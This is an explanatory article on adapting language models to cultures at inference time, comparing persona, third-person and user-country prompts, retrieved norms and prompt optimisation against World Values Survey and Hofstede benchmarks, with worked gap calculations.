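# Adapting language models to a culture at inference time: persona prompts and retrieved local norms

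## What does it mean to adapt a model to a culture without retraining it?

Inference-time adaptation means changing what a language model does through the text it receives in use, without changing its parameters. The parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input text into output text. To adapt a model to a culture, people mostly either tell it whose viewpoint to take or give it statements about local customs. A developer can also include either of these in standing instructions, which users often never see.

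The alternative is retraining, in which a developer gathers text or example answers from the culture and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. Few people have the resources for this, as Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, but anyone who can type can try a prompt. Their examples of retraining are a Swedish version of GPT from AI Sweden and a Japanese government project.

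### Where a default viewpoint comes from

A language model learns by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually came next would have been a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to hold a great deal of information about grammar, the world, and what people tend to say in given circumstances. If most of the dinner scenes in the collection take place in American homes, the most probable continuation of a dinner scene with no stated location is an American one. Training collections are culturally lopsided, as *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

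A second round of training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write good answers for it to imitate, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the parameters toward what those people preferred. The model also learns their ideas of what is polite or sensible. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models lean toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The possible reasons they list are the skewed training text, the human feedback, the English wording of their own prompts and the outlook of a US-based development team. They say this is partly speculation, because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained the later models.

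None of this changes when somebody uses the model. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from two things, the parameters θ and the context *c*, which is all the text in front of it at that moment:

p(next token | *c*, θ)

Retraining changes a model's parameters θ, whereas inference-time adaptation changes only the context *c*, so the old behaviour returns when the added text is removed. An instruction to answer as a person from Ghana changes which continuations are probable, but the model can draw only on what it learned about Ghana in training. Retrieved text can also supply information that was never in the training collection, although the model still processes it with the same parameters.

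### One question, four inputs

Suppose a traveller in Tehran is eating with a friend's family and asks an assistant what to say when the host offers more food. The local convention is to decline politely at first and then accept, according to a training example from *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes out relevant norms for a second, unchanged model to use. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that such statements are true of a whole nation, and this one is used here as an illustration. The wordings in the table are invented.

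| Method | Standing instructions | What arrives with the question |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | "I'm at dinner with a friend's family. They've offered me more food and I'd like some. What do I say?" |
| Cultural persona prompt | None | "Answer as a person born and living in Iran would." Then the same question. |
| Retrieved norm | None | The same question, then: "Background: in Iran, a guest first declines more food politely, then accepts." |
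| System prompt | "You help people travelling in Iran. Take local table manners into account, and mention that families differ." | The same question, with nothing added. |

In the first case nothing tells the model where the dinner is, and a plain "yes, please" is the likely advice.

The persona prompt names the country but supplies no information about manners, so any improvement has to come from what the model already learned about Iran. It is also a little awkward for a request for advice. Tao and colleagues wrote their version, which begins "You are an average human being born in" a given country, for survey questions, where the model is meant to answer as somebody else. The traveller wants guidance for an outsider, and a person who has been to many such dinners might not think to explain the custom. Two related wordings avoid the role-play. A user-country prompt states that the user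 comes from a named country, and a third-person prompt asks the model to predict how a person from that country would answer.

When software searches a collection or the web for a local norm and pastes it into the prompt, the model doesn't need to have learned that norm in training. Relevance is still a problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants advice on sunscreen. In some places, a useful answer also covers what clothing people expect to see, but nothing in a question about sunscreen suggests that. A search can also return a norm that is wrong or irrelevant, so their system's instructions warn the model that the background "may be incomplete or wrong" and tell it to use the material only where relevant.

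The system prompt is a part of the input where a developer can put any content. Tao and colleagues put their persona sentence there for every model except the oldest, GPT-3, and retrieved norms can go there too. In practice, it differs from the rest of the input because a developer writes it once and it applies to every conversation, even if a customer has since flown on to Seoul.

### Facts, norms and values

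"Adapting to a culture" can mean getting facts about it right, respecting its norms of conduct, or reflecting its values. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Persian has a word, *taarof*, for this kind of ritual courtesy. This is a fact about a culture, and a reference book can settle whether a model has it right. A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a given kind of situation, such as the expectation that a guest will decline the first offer of food. Norms depend on conditions, such as who is offering, on what occasion, and how well the people know each other. A statement that omits these conditions can mislead even when it is broadly true. A practice can also be common without being obligatory. Zhang and colleagues warn that generated norms can obscure this distinction, and they want users to be able to contest a norm or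 reject advice based on it.

In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management* (2011), Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist whose work shaped much of this research, drew culture as an onion. The outer layers are symbols, heroes and rituals, which an outsider can see without understanding what they mean. Values are the core, and an observer can only infer them from how people act and how they answer questionnaires. Hofstede added that one should not always take those answers literally.

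Yao and colleagues further argue that agreeing with an abstract statement doesn't determine how someone will interpret the value, or what they will trade it against, in a concrete case. Two people can both endorse respect for elders, for example, but disagree about what it requires when a father objects to his daughter's choice of job. Members of one community also differ among themselves, so Yao and colleagues set the target as the distribution of judgments within a community rather than a single "correct" Japanese or Singaporean answer.

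Studies do not always separate these targets. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) cautions that a test can look cross-cultural while covering only one narrow part of culture, such as trivia about a country or a questionnaire on national values. The traveller's hosts could infer very little about how the guest would behave from a high score on a quiz about Iranian food.

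### Country as a stand-in for culture

Researchers have to decide whose culture they mean, and they nearly always use a proxy for it. Of the 90 studies that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. In a later and larger review, *CultureMINE* (2026), language is the main proxy in 72.8% of papers and geography in 22.2%. However, studies that prompt a model and compare its answers with survey data mostly use country, because the big surveys draw national samples and a country's name is easy to put in a prompt.

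Language has obvious problems as a proxy for culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it as a working assumption but acknowledges that French writing from France gets far more attention than French writing from Senegal, and that Egyptians may express their opinions online in English. Using country as the proxy avoids these two problems but introduces others.

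According to *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), country can stand in for culture only if people within a country hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones. This is plausible because schools, laws and media have mostly operated within national borders, and for most of history most people stayed within them too. But migration and shared media blur the differences, and many borders never followed cultural lines. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

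Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was among people in the same country. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries.

Hofstede replied to this sort of criticism that his model describes nations, not individuals. That is a fair defence of comparing national averages, but a weaker defence of writing "an average person from Nigeria" into a prompt and then treating the output as what a particular Nigerian user thinks. The average also hides differences in region, religion, age and class, and it has no obvious place for emigrants or for minorities whose community spans a border. Yao and colleagues defined culture more carefully by recruiting participants on several criteria at once, including nationality, ethnicity, length of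 residence, main language, family background and the culture participants identified with. This is expensive, and few studies do it.

### The human yardsticks

To tell whether a prompt has moved a model toward a culture, a researcher needs a record of what people in that culture say. Researchers usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Interviewers give the same questionnaire to a representative sample in each society, covering religion, family, work, politics, tolerance and other topics. The seventh wave includes data up to 2022, with a late addition for India from 2023. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page, the eighth wave started in January 2024 and runs through 2026.

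Researchers often combine the WVS with the European Values Study. The joint file for 2017–2022 holds answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page. Tao and colleagues used data from as early as 2005 and averaged each country's survey years, so some of their human reference points partly reflect opinions that are now two decades old.

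Hundreds of questions are hard to compare at a glance, so many studies use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from ten of them. The ten cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two short indexes, one of political priorities and one of the qualities people want in children. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation, and the two strongest become the axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains it as the weight of religious doctrine in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression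 values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

The map is a severe simplification, since its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in individual people's answers to the ten questions in the replication by Tao and colleagues. Inglehart and Welzel put the figure above 70% for differences between countries, so the map describes countries much better than it describes the people in them. The survey's own account also describes movement toward the upper right as "emancipatory moral progression", but a researcher can measure distances on the map without accepting this theory.

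Hofstede's dimensions are the other common yardstick. They began with more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries, and each now gives a country a score from roughly 0 to 100:

- power distance, or how far less powerful people accept that power is unequal;
- individualism, the extent to which people feel independent of larger groups;
- masculinity, which concerns how sharply a society separates the emotional roles of men and women;
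- uncertainty avoidance, meaning anxiety in the face of the unknown;
- long-term orientation, a focus on preparing for the future over keeping to the past;
- indulgence, or how freely people gratify the wish to enjoy life.

Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* calls the resulting world maps rough "climate maps" and says that only the worldwide pattern is meaningful, not the numbers by themselves.

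### The cultural gap and the share closed

The cultural gap is the measured distance between a model's answers and those of people from the target culture. On the Inglehart-Welzel map both are points, because a researcher can put the same ten questions to the model and run its answers through the same formula. The gap is then the straight-line distance:

*d* = √[(*x*_model − *x*_country)² + (*y*_model − *y*_country)²]

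Other studies compare answers question by question, or compare the whole spread of responses, and distances from different methods are not interchangeable. The share of the gap closed puts the change on a common scale:

share closed = (*d* before − *d* after) / *d* before

An invented country sits at (−0.8, −1.2), and a model's default answers place the model at (1.0, 1.2). The differences are 1.8 and 2.4, so the gap is √(3.24 + 5.76) = 3.0. A persona prompt moves the model to (−2.0, −1.2), which reduces the gap to 1.2 and so closes (3.0 − 1.2) / 3.0 = 60% of it. But the model has overshot, and its answers are now more survival-minded than those of the country's people. If the prompt had moved the model only to (0.4, −1.2), it would also have closed 60% of the gap, because the score measures distance without showing whether the model moved too far or not far enough.

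The share closed can also mislead when the starting gap is small. If a second country starts only 0.2 away from the model and a prompt widens the gap to 0.8, the share closed is −300%. Averaging the two countries' shares gives −120%, which makes the prompt seem very harmful. If we average their gaps first, the same prompt reduces the gap from 1.6 to 1.0, or 37.5% closed, which appears to be decent progress.

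## How is a cultural persona prompt built, and how much does its wording matter?

A cultural persona prompt can be as short as "You are a citizen of Jordan." The writer still has to decide how to describe the person, whether the model should speak as that person or about them, whether it should reason before answering, and which language to use. The wordings in the table follow ones researchers have tried, with Jordan filled in.

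| What varies | Option | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Country alone | "You are a citizen of Jordan." |
| | Country and demographics | "You are a married man of 46 from Irbid, Jordan. You consider yourself lower middle class." |
| | A name | "You are a person named Mr. Haddad." |
| Speaker | The model, in a role | "Answer as if you are from Jordan." |
| | The user | "I am from Jordan." |
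| | A predicted third person | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" |
| Reasoning | None | "Respond with only the number." |
| | Before the answer | "First give your reasoning in one paragraph, then choose an option." |
| Language | English or the local language | Any of the above, in English or Arabic |

In a survey experiment, the prompt also contains the question, its answer options and an instruction about format. Changing the format can also change the answers, so a fair comparison of wordings keeps the format fixed.

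### Country, demographics or a name

A prompt for "a person from Egypt" does not distinguish a graduate in Cairo from a labourer in Aswan. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* therefore bases its personas on real survey respondents, each described by six traits: region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The aim was to predict individual people's answers, which requires this sort of detail. Adding it may give worse results for someone who only wants the national pattern.

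Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested the effect of adding gender and age to a national persona. They used JEV, an unusual model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave matched Saudi and American personas the 24 questions of Hofstede's questionnaire, then compared the gap between the two sets of answers with the gap between the countries' published scores. When an English persona named only the country, JEV's answers reproduced 96% of the published gap, measured along its direction. This fell to 88% with gender or age added and 85% with both. In Arabic it fell further, from 81% to 64% and then 57%. The traits may weaken one another's effects, since changing the persona from young to elderly moved JEV's answers about as much as changing its nationality.

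These percentages make the model look more accurate than it is, because they ignore movement in any other direction. When Asseri and Asseri counted that as well, JEV's Saudi-American difference departed from the published one by about 60% of its size. The main reason was long-term orientation, on which JEV's Saudi personas scored well below its American ones, although Hofstede's Saudi score is slightly above the American one.

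Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe earlier work in which irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, cut performance on tasks with objective answers by up to 30 percentage points. They expect persona details to help most on questions where people disagree. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model often gives that answer by default, and adding a persona can then only make it less likely to do so.

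A name can also replace an explicit label. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, described Americans of different ethnic groups and genders by a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), by categories like those on a form ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They combined each kind of description with three ways of giving the model its role: a direct "You are…", a third-person "Think of…", and an invented interview in which the persona has already answered a few questions about itself. Of the 47 papers they reviewed, 30 used the direct form and only four used the interview.

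Five open models then wrote self-descriptions and answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Both the names and the interview made the self-descriptions less stereotyped and, in most of the models, more varied. When the prompt used the word "Hispanic", some models wrote part of their self-descriptions in another language, although every prompt was in English. This almost never happened when the prompt used names instead.

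The survey answers improved less. In OLMo-2-7B, the model that came closest to the real respondents, the interview reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when it stated ethnicity and gender. With names instead, the distance stayed at 0.14 regardless of how the model was given its role. Random answers would have produced a distance of 0.25.

Names can also suggest the wrong culture. Lutz and colleagues used "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname associated with Black Americans, but a model described a person with that name as a history enthusiast from Paris. They studied groups within one country, and only in English, so their results are at best suggestive for prompts about nations. But a surname seems an even weaker guide to a country than to an ethnic group, because families keep their names when they emigrate.

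### Four ways to ask the same question

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) kept the question and the country fixed and changed only who was supposed to be answering. They put 101 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They left out questions that make little sense for a model, such as those on the respondent's own health, or outside one country, such as those on local political parties.

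The questions covered 13 pairings of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China. Each model received four versions of each question, all in the local language. One version named no country. The others added a user-country prompt ("I am from Kenya."), a persona prompt ("Answer as if you are from Kenya.") or a third-person prompt ("How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"). With one answer for each combination of the four models, four versions, 101 questions and 13 pairings, there were 21,008 answers.

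The starting point was the model's answer to the same question in English with no country named. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how far that answer was from the real answers of people in the target country, and then did the same for the answer to the adapted prompt:

directional alignment = baseline gap − response gap

A positive number means the prompt moved the model's answers closer to those of the country's people. For questions with ordered options, the gap is the normalized Wasserstein distance. When the model gives one answer, this is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers, divided by the total number of steps on the scale. For unordered options, the gap is the share of people who chose a different answer from the model.

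Take an invented country where 60% of people call religion very important, 20% rather important, 10% not very important and 10% not at all important. Asked in English, a model picks "not very important". That is two steps from the largest group and one step from the groups on either side of it:

baseline gap = (0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / 3 = 0.50

With the country named, it picks "very important":

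response gap = (0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) / 3 = 0.23

Directional alignment is 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27, so the prompt closed a little over half of the gap. No other option would have scored better. The other 0.23 remains because people in the country disagree and the model gave only one answer. For the same reason, none of the models in the experiment could have closed the whole gap, and the percentages below are lower than they would be if measured against the best achievable score.

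For GPT-5.4, the persona prompt reduced the average gap from 0.344 to 0.313, a directional alignment of 0.031, or about 9% of the gap. The third-person prompt reduced it from 0.343 to 0.270, a reduction of about 21%. The starting gaps vary slightly within each row because Wedgwood and colleagues could not score questions that a model declined to answer.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Third person |
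|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 → 0.341 (−1%) | 0.343 → 0.336 (2%) | 0.344 → 0.313 (9%) | 0.343 → 0.270 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 → 0.319 (−3%) | 0.310 → 0.292 (6%) | 0.311 → 0.291 (6%) | 0.312 → 0.293 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 → 0.348 (3%) | 0.362 → 0.324 (10%) | 0.368 → 0.309 (16%) | 0.366 → 0.291 (20%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 → 0.345 (−11%) | 0.317 → 0.324 (−2%) | 0.317 → 0.297 (6%) | 0.317 → 0.283 (11%) |

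For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked best. It beat the persona prompt in all 13 pairings for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and in 11 for Qwen. The user-country prompt did little for GPT-5.4 and slightly harmed Qwen. This is hard to call a failure, because a user who writes "I am from Kenya" has not asked the model to answer like a Kenyan, and a model that keeps its answer is arguably doing what the user wanted.

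Each of the three country prompts closed about 6% of Claude's gap with the survey, and the prediction beat the persona in only seven of the 13 pairings. The wording did affect Claude's answers, which moved 0.150 from the baseline on average with the user-country prompt and 0.209 with the third-person prompt, but the additional movement brought them no closer to the survey.

Gemini's figures are somewhat uncertain because it often gave no usable answer. It answered 86% of questions under the persona prompt and 79% under the third-person prompt, while GPT-5.4 answered about 97% under both. Most of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic, with fewer in Russian and Hindi. Arabic-speaking countries were also among those where country prompts helped most, so answering every question might have changed Gemini's score.

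The gains were concentrated in a few subjects. GPT-5.4 improved most on questions about religion and science, where its directional alignment under the third-person prompt was 0.187, compared with 0.073 across all questions. The pattern was similar for Gemini and Qwen. Predictions about gender roles also improved, especially Qwen's, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini did well on work and economic fairness. The models did much worse on trust in institutions, fair elections and what people consider essential to democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are compared with the world average and did not predict the high trust that people in China report. Qwen's predictions on trust and on democracy were slightly worse than its default answers.

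Wedgwood and colleagues think the models have a rough picture of each country, which helps where the country differs plainly from the English-speaking default. Three of the four models, for example, got their best third-person result on Jordan. Every model had difficulty with Britain, Canada and the United States, because the corrections needed are small and a rough picture doesn't show where to make them. Qwen's predictions for all three were further from the survey than its default answers were.

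The comparison is flawed because every prompt, including the third-person one, ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. A model asked what someone from Jordan would say was therefore also told to fall back on its own opinion. This could have weakened the third-person prompt and made the advantage of prediction look smaller than it is, but there is no way to check this with these data. Each approach also had only one wording per language, so some of the differences may come from the wording rather than the approach.

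### Reasoning like an anthropologist

The prompts so far ask for an answer and nothing else. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, from 2024, introduced anthropological prompting, which makes the model reason about the person first. The prompt opens with seven short notes taken from the methods of anthropology:

1. Insiders and outsiders see a question differently. Anthropologists call the two perspectives emic and etic.
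2. Answers depend on where people come from, what language they speak and who their relatives are.
3. Personal values and experience shape how people understand daily life.
4. Income, wealth and class matter.
5. No culture is better than another.
6. Age and place matter.
7. People respond to the exact phrasing of a question.

The six-trait persona comes next, along with a warning that others will read the answer and an instruction to convince them that the persona chose it. The model then writes one paragraph of reasoning based on the notes and puts the number of its chosen option on a new line.

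*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* tests anthropological prompting on GPT-3.5, in English, with personas based on Egyptian respondents to the WVS. The researchers made the test harder by leaving out questions that an Egyptian and a demographically matched American had answered identically. GPT-3.5 gave the respondent's exact answer 24.4% of the time with the ordinary persona prompt and 28.4% with anthropological prompting. With partial credit for near misses, the score rose from 48.3% to 51.0%. The ordinary prompt had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers took the majority of five answers from it and only one answer from the new prompt. The paper also reports more even results across social classes and levels of education.

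This four-point gain is modest, and its cause is unclear. The new prompt added both the seven notes and a paragraph of reasoning, and the comparison did not include a version with the reasoning alone. GPT-3.5 did not reason at length unless prompted to. Many later models do so by default, so they may already have whatever part of the gain came from reasoning, and the same seven notes may not add four points today.

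### The language of the prompt

Writing the prompt in Arabic instead of English helped GPT-3.5 a little, raising its lenient score against the Egyptian survey from 47.1% to 50.2%. But the score of Llama-2, which had learned mostly from English text, fell from 48.0% to 44.7%.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) ran a much larger comparison, testing ten models, mostly from 2024, on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Some prompts relied on the language alone, and others added an instruction such as "reply from the perspective of an American person", in English or in the local language. Naming the culture brought the answers closer to the human ones than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. The newer models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since switching to the local language without naming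 a country moved three of the four slightly away from the survey answers.

If using the local language does make a difference, the cause could be the language of the persona description or that of the questions. Asseri and Asseri tested this by varying the two separately. When JEV received the questions in English, its answers covered 104% of the published Saudi-American difference with an English persona and 97% with an Arabic one. When the questions were in Arabic, the figures were 72% and 70%. Translating the questions therefore lowered the percentage much more than translating the persona did. On whether people should never break an organisation's rules, JEV's Saudi and American personas differed clearly in English and hardly at all in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation of the questionnaire, so the effect may come from its phrasing rather than from Arabic itself.

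### Letting software write the prompt

Writing a persona prompt involves many choices, so a researcher can use software to search through them. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with DSPy, a programming framework for optimising the wording of prompts. The software changes only the instruction that tells the model which country to represent, while the survey questions and answer format stay the same.

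One model, the proposer, writes a batch of candidate instructions. The target model then answers the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map for each country in a training set, once under every candidate. The software places the answers on the map, measures the straight-line distance to each country's people, and looks for the wording *w* with the smallest average distance over the *N* training countries:

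best wording = the *w* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *d*(country, *w*)

Eren and colleagues tried two search methods. COPRO rewrites the best instruction found so far, tests the rewrites, and repeats. MIPROv2 starts from a more varied set of instructions, can add worked examples, and uses the scores so far to decide which combination to test next. They split the countries into five groups and tested each group with prompts optimised on the other four, to check that a wording also works for countries that weren't used to optimise it.

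The hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of [country]", much like the persona sentence Tao and colleagues used. The table compares it with the strongest version of DSPy, which combined MIPROv2 with a large proposer, GPT-OSS 120B. The percentages are shares of the gap closed.

| Target model | No country | Hand-written prompt | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 (56%) | 1.35 (39%) |
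| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 (29%) | 0.82 (71%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 (35%) | 1.50 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 (39%) | 1.37 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 (44%) | 1.36 (57%) |

DSPy's prompts beat the plain hand-written prompt for four of the five models, by a wide margin for Llama 4. For Llama 3.3, the hand-written prompt was better than any that DSPy found. The results depended heavily on the proposer, the model that writes the candidate prompts. When Eren and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as the proposer, MIPROv2 clearly beat the hand-written prompt only for Llama 4. With either proposer, COPRO did so only for Llama 4. Optimisation is therefore worth trying, but its results are worth comparing with the hand-written prompt.

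The 29–56% reduction in the gap for these models and the 9% reduction for GPT-5.4 aren't directly comparable, because the two studies measure the gap differently. Eren and colleagues measure the distance between a model's position on a map and a country's average, which can fall to zero. Wedgwood and colleagues compare one answer with a whole population's answers, so some gap always remains. The map is also based on only ten questions, including one about the importance of God, and country prompts worked best on religion in the longer questionnaire.

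Eren and colleagues also judged the prompts by the same score the optimiser was set up to improve. They tested the prompts on new countries but with the same questions. An instruction could therefore become very good at producing the right ten answers without being any better in a conversation about marriage or work. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map does not guarantee appropriate behaviour in open-ended use.

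### Why might a prediction work better than a role?

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the third-person prompt changes the model's task from giving its own answer, influenced by a country's name, to predicting a respondent's answer. This describes the difference well, but explanations of why predicting should be easier are still conjecture.

One possible explanation is that developers train an assistant to speak as itself, and a request to be someone from Jordan conflicts with that training. Asking for a prediction avoids the conflict, because a model can report that most Jordanians consider God very important without adopting the belief. Lutz and colleagues suspected a conflict of this kind when Gemma 3 kept dropping its persona and answering as an AI assistant. However, Gemini refused more predictions than role-plays, which is evidence against this explanation.

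The training text may also favour predictions. Much of the training text about Jordan, especially in English, was probably written by non-Jordanians, for example in news stories and reports on opinion polls. A question about "someone from Jordan" resembles that material more than a first-person role does. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite earlier researchers who suspected that models learn about other cultures largely from an outsider's perspective. If so, a prediction draws on what outsiders write about a country and will repeat their mistakes.

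A third conjecture is that persona questions suit the way assistants choose among answers. Fröhling and colleagues review evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it better at giving the most common answer and worse at reproducing the spread of answers. Llama 3.3 70B was an extreme case in experiments by Lutz and colleagues. It put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases, yet it was good at identifying the majority view. A question like "How would someone from Jordan answer?" asks for the typical answer, which usually scores well when each model can give only one.

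The advantage of prediction may also be less general than the results from the three successful models suggest. Lutz and colleagues found that third-person wording did not improve their best model's survey answers compared with a direct role. For JEV, a third-person wording gave the weakest result of eight request designs in Arabic. It covered 42% of the published Saudi-American difference, while the others covered between 62% and 72%. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested YandexGPT-5-Lite, a small Russian model, whose directional alignment on Russia was 0.020 with a persona and 0.010 with a prediction. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared "Imagine you are a person who" with "Consider a person who" in questions about emotions. The overall structure of the answers barely changed, and the wording affected only a few models.

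Asking for a prediction also doesn't stop models from making societies look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models to predict how appropriate survey participants in 90 societies would find various everyday acts, and also asked them directly how appropriate each act was in the named society. The models understated the differences between societies with every wording.

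A cleaner experiment would test several wordings of each framing and change the closing instruction to match, so that a prompt asking for a prediction never mentions the model's own view. Even if the prediction framing performed best, it would not suit every purpose. For example, predicting what an Iranian guest would say doesn't show the traveller in Tehran whether the hosts expect the same of a foreigner.

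## How far do country prompts close the gap with national surveys?

Tao and colleagues found that telling OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer as a person from a named country closed about 35% of its gap with national surveys, on average over 107 countries and territories. The prompt removed nearly the whole gap in some of them but opened a wide gap in others where there had hardly been one. Several later studies repeat or adapt this design.

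### From ten answers to a distance

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, using only English prompts. They compared the models' answers with those of 393,536 people in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The survey data covered 112 countries and territories, but the comparison excluded five, including Egypt and Uzbekistan, because the data had no valid answers from them to at least one of the ten map questions.

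Each model first answered as "an average human being" with no nationality, and then as one born and living in each country. Tao and colleagues used ten wordings to make the result depend less on one phrasing. Nine combined "average", "typical" or no adjective with "human being", "person" or "individual", and the tenth used "world citizen". Each model gave 10,700 country-prompted answers, except GPT-3, which OpenAI retired before they could run more than one wording.

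The route from ten answers to a distance has five steps:

1. Express each answer as a number of standard deviations above or below the survey average. If people's answers to a question average 7 with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 4 becomes −1.
2. Multiply the ten results by one set of weights and add them up to get a first score, PC1. A second set of weights gives PC2. Both sets come from the human answers alone.
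3. Rescale the scores to the published map: *x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. Scores of 1.5 and 0.3, for example, put the model at (3.10, 0.47).
4. Average the points from the ten wordings.
5. Measure the straight line to the country's own point, which comes from its people's answers by the same formula. An invented country at (−0.80, −0.43) is √(3.90² + 0.90²) = 4.00 away.

With no country named in the prompt, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra on this map, but 4.00 from Libya and 4.10 from Jordan, its most distant country. The other models were also closest to rich Western countries, such as Sweden for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Netherlands for GPT-4 Turbo. All five models leaned toward self-expression values. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend from older to newer models.

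### What naming the country changed

| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Share of the gap closed | Countries improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71% |

Country prompts brought GPT-3 closer to the survey results for four countries in five, but closed only 12% of the gap. With GPT-4o, they closed almost three times as much of the gap, though a smaller share of countries improved. GPT-4o's remaining distance averaged 1.57, roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

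For GPT-4o, the prompt reduced the distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, which closes 91% of the gap. The five largest increases in distance were for Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan. The distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distances to Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland each rose from less than 0.6 to more than 2.2. GPT-4o was already 2.40 away from Taiwan, and naming it in the prompt increased the distance to 3.94.

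### How a prompt can spoil a good match

Without a country prompt, the distance between a model's answers and a national survey depends on how close the country is to the model's defaults. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 from Finland's survey results, a match it could reach without using anything it had learned about Finns. Once the prompt names Finland, the distance depends on how accurate the model's picture of Finland is, and it rose to 2.43. A prompt improves the match only if the model's picture of the country is closer to the survey than its default answers are. For Finland, that required a distance below 0.20, which is very hard to achieve, while for Jordan any distance below 4.10 would have been an improvement.

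In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, only 25% of Japanese respondents named hard work among the most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share of the 11 countries. Models chose it 51% of the time when prompted in Japanese with no culture named. When an English prompt asked for a Japanese perspective, they chose it 73% of the time, so the models' portrayal of Japan widened the gap with the survey from 26 to 48 percentage points.

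The format of the answers may add to the problem. A national average can fall anywhere on a scale, but a model has to pick one option. If 60% of a country's people say that most others can be trusted, a model that picks this majority answer gets the same score as a country where everybody agrees. Several such answers together could push a persona well past the real population. This is a conjecture, and the distances alone cannot confirm it because they do not show the direction of the error. It also doesn't explain Taiwan, where the default left plenty of room for improvement but the prompted answers were even further from the survey.

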